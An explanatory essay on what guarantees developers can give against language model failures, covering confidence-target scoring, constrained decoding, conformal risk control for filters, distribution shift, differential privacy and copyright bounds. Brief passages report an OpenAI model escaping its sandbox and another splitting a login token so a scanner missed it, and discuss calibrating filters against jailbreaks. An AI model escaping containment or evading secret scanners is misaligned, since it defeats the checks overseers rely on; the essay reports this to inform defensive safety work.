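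They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a target of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. Even a model that follows this rule perfectly will make some mistakes, since an answer with 95% confidence should be wrong one time in 20. The target limits how unsure a model may be when it answers, and only a target of 100% would exclude errors altogether.

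### Rules that a program can check

Removing every harmful answer need not change a model much. If 1% of the answers to a request are harmful, a model that gives only the other 99%, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the original of $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. Knowing which answers to exclude is the hard part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that training can achieve for a given divergence, but it assumes a reward model that scores every answer correctly.

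For some failures, a program can provide such a perfect score. It can check whether a text is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), whether a date has eight digits, or whether a chess move is legal. Constrained decoding enforces a rule of this kind while the model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and sets the probability of all others to zero:

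$$p'(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{m(y_{\le t})\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} m(y_{<t}, v)\, p(v \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if some valid output begins with the text so far plus the new token, and 0 otherwise. The sum over all possible tokens $v$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a form requires a digit next, the model can choose only among digits.

This removes the failure from the system in the strict sense that an invalid output now has a probability of exactly zero. No prompt can change that, because the program applies the rule after the model has computed its probabilities. The guarantee covers only finished outputs, since the model might reach its length limit partway through. It also depends on the code being correct, and it disappears if someone runs the model without the program.

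A valid output can still be wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) points out that a model can extract the wrong medication from a clinical note and put it in a valid record. A badly designed rule can even cause a failure. If a form requires a date and has no option for "unknown", a model that would otherwise have said it didn't know the date has to invent one.

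Similar rules can limit what software agents do. A program outside the model can reject any command that isn't on an approved list, regardless of what led the model to issue it. Such a rule holds only if the software enforcing it works, as OpenAI learned when a model escaped its sandbox.

### A threshold that controls the average

No program can reliably recognise a harmful answer or an invented fact, so a developer has to rely on an imperfect detector. The developer can still guarantee a limit on how often failures get past the detector on average, however poor the detector is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose the detector's threshold to meet that limit.

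The developer first collects $n$ labelled outputs, called calibration examples. Each has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which measures the harm done when the detector's strictness is $\lambda$. For a filter, the loss could be 1 if the output is harmful and the filter lets it through, and 0 otherwise. The developer then chooses the most lenient setting that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le r$$

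where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $r$ is the target. The expected loss on the next output is then at most $r$.

With 999 calibration examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a target of 1%, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{total loss} + 1}{1{,}000} \le 0.01$$

so the total loss can be at most 9. That allows nine complete failures, or 18 half-failures with a loss of 0.5 each. A developer might see these results:

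| Filter blocks scores of at least | Failures among 999 examples | (Failures + 1) / 1,000 | Meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 | 3.2% | No |
| 0.7 | 14 | 1.5% | No |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.5% | Yes |

The developer would choose 0.5, which meets the target and blocks fewer harmless outputs than 0.3.

The added 1 stands for the next output. Suppose the developer could see that output's loss and chose the threshold using all 1,000 outputs, keeping their total loss to 10 or less. If the new output is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss would be at most 10/1,000. In reality, the developer can't see its loss and counts it as a complete failure. This makes the threshold at least as strict, so the expected loss is no higher.

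The argument depends on three conditions. First, a stricter setting must not increase the loss on any example. Second, the strictest setting must meet the target, which a filter can do by blocking everything. Third, the calibration examples and the new output must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent samples from the same traffic meet this third condition.

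A low target failure rate requires a lot of labelled data. With 98 examples and a target of 1%, the formula gives 1/99 even if none of the examples is a failure. That is above the target, so the developer would have to block everything. A target of one in a million needs at least 999,999 examples, about a third as many as the rule of three requires for 95% confidence. *CARE* (2026) applies the same formula to a more modest goal, limiting hallucinations in medical summaries.

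### What an average leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over calibration sets as well as over new outputs. A developer who calibrates only once may therefore get a loss above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a program that marks growths in medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the program missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of this variation came from the choice of test images.

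A developer who wants more assurance can require a high probability that the chosen threshold itself meets the target. For a threshold fixed in advance, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% allows at most 4 failures in 999 examples, compared with 9 when only the average failure rate has to meet the target.

The failures may also mostly affect one group. If 5% of requests are in a language that the detector handles poorly, the filter could let through harmful answers to 20% of those requests and to none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 1%. The average also includes blocked outputs. If the filter blocks 90% of outputs, a rate of 1% over all outputs could mean that 10% of the outputs users receive are harmful.

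Limiting the error rate among delivered answers can be expensive. Kotte calculates how many answers a system must withhold if it can't change them. For losses between 0 and 1, the minimum share is

$$\frac{\mu - r}{1 - r}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average error before any filtering and $r$ is the target. The most efficient system withholds only answers that are completely wrong. With an average error of 24% and a target of 10%, it would withhold about 15.6 of every 100 answers, leaving 8.4 errors among the other 84.4. Those figures come from a model with 72 billion weights that picked out names in news text. On a set of general knowledge questions, where five smaller models had an average error of 80%, the minimum was 78.2%. Real detectors also withhold some correct answers, so they have to withhold more than this.

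### When new inputs are different

Calibration guarantees little for inputs that differ from the calibration examples. If the live outputs and their labels come from a different distribution, and no event's probability differs between the two distributions by more than $d$, the expected loss can be as high as $r + d$. With a target $r$ of 1% and a $d$ of 10 percentage points, the guarantee weakens to 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers calibration examples drawn from different distributions.

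A developer who knows how the inputs have changed can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. If questions about medicine are three times as common in live use as in the calibration set, each medical example can count three times in the formula. This works provided that the weights are right and that only the mix of inputs has changed, not how the system behaves on each kind. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of input that is missing from the calibration set.

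Kotte tested thresholds without such a correction, choosing them on one dataset and using them on another where the model's average error was above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A threshold that adapted to feedback did no better, but this may not be a fair test of adaptive methods. The paper's update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through. A separate monitor that received the correct label for every answer did not certify any of the 16 cases. This is safer than a false guarantee, but few developers can get correct labels for all their live traffic.

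For attacks, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest counting an example as a failure if any of a specified set of changes to the input would make the model fail. A developer could apply 50 known jailbreaks to every calibration request and choose a threshold using the worst result for each request. The guarantee then covers attacks that use any of those 50 jailbreaks on similar requests, but not attacks that use a new one.

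### Guarantees for longer texts, pictures and agents

A developer might want to calibrate settings other than a detector's threshold. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of outputs. One application addresses the risk that an image generator may reproduce a picture memorised from its training data. The system changes the prompt step by step and generates another picture each time. Calibration determines how cautiously the system must choose a picture so that, with at least the target probability, the result is not memorised. Other applications concern the answers of software agents and whether a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions.

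Their theorem also relaxes one of the original conditions by requiring greater caution to help only on average, so it may do harm in individual cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) goes further and allows losses that rise and fall, as long as adding one example wouldn't change the chosen setting too much. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues let the system abstain and count this as acceptable, so that some setting always meets the target. A system could meet a demanding target by abstaining most of the time, so a developer should report how often it abstains.

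Removing doubtful claims from a long answer can also leave text that no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model used to repair the text may add new false claims. The paper instead calibrates the sampling of whole answers, making reliable ones more likely without a repair step.

All these guarantees depend on how the developer measures the loss. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the labelling of correct answers as a bottleneck for open-ended text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) avoids human labels by defining risk as

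$$R_G(x, y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y)$$

where $G$ is the probability that a guardrail model gives to the answer $y$ being safe after the prompt $x$. This lets a program compute the risk of any answer, but the certificate then limits the guardrail's score, not the harm itself.

### Limits on copying the training data

When the failure is that a model repeats a private record or a copyrighted text, the developer can compare the model with one that never saw it. Differential privacy makes this comparison for a training procedure $A$. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

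$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ and a very small $\delta$ mean the record hardly affects the result. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the weights in a training step and adding random noise. Suppose a model trained without someone's record would produce their phone number with a probability of one in a billion. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $\delta$ is negligible, training on the record can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a billion. The guarantee covers the weights, so it holds however many prompts someone tries, even if they have a copy of the model.

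Differential privacy protects single records, but the same information often appears in several. If the phone number is in ten records, the factor becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the bound rises to nearly one half. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from inferring something about a person from other people's records. The noise makes the model less accurate. The developer has to add it during training, so the method can't repair an ordinary model that has already memorised a record.

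For copyright, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes near access-freeness. It compares the model $p$ with a "safe" model that had no access to the work $C$. In the stricter version of the definition, every output $y$ must satisfy

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k_x}\, \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

for each prompt $x$, where a smaller $k_x$ gives more protection. If a model that had never seen a passage would write it with a probability of $10^{-30}$, and $k_x$ is 20, the probability can rise by a factor of about a million, to $10^{-24}$.

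A developer can build such a model by splitting the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they all add up to 1. It is likely to write a passage from a work only if both models are, including the safe model, which was not trained on the work. If the smaller probabilities add up to one half before rescaling, no output becomes more than twice as likely as under the safe model. The method fails if copies of a work end up in both halves.

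The bound applies to one answer at a time. Someone could ask for the passage in 100 pieces, and if each request may double the probability, the combined probability could rise by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, which cancels the protection in the example. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition doesn't guarantee protection against copying through many prompts, or even through a single prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

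### Which failures allow a guarantee?

A developer can guarantee that a failure will never occur if a program can recognise the failure exactly and stop it. For example, a developer can guarantee that an agent will not delete anything outside a particular folder, but not that it will never delete anything the user needs, because what the user needs depends on what they want and may not be recorded anywhere.

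If people can recognise the failure but no program can, the developer can still promise a low average failure rate on inputs like those in the calibration set. This works well for accidental failures in systems whose inputs change little, such as a hospital system that summarises the same kinds of notes every day. It is much weaker against attackers, who look for inputs unlike those in the calibration set.

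Whether an output is a failure can depend on its context. The same explanation of a chemical reaction can help a student pass an exam or help someone make a poison, and a detector that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, praise is sycophantic only when the work doesn't deserve it. More context would help with both problems, but users can lie about their intentions.

Developers often handle such failures by defining a substitute that a program can check, such as a list of banned substances or a rule against sending passwords. The guarantee then covers only what the program checks. For example, a scanner for login tokens missed one that OpenAI's long-running model had split in two.
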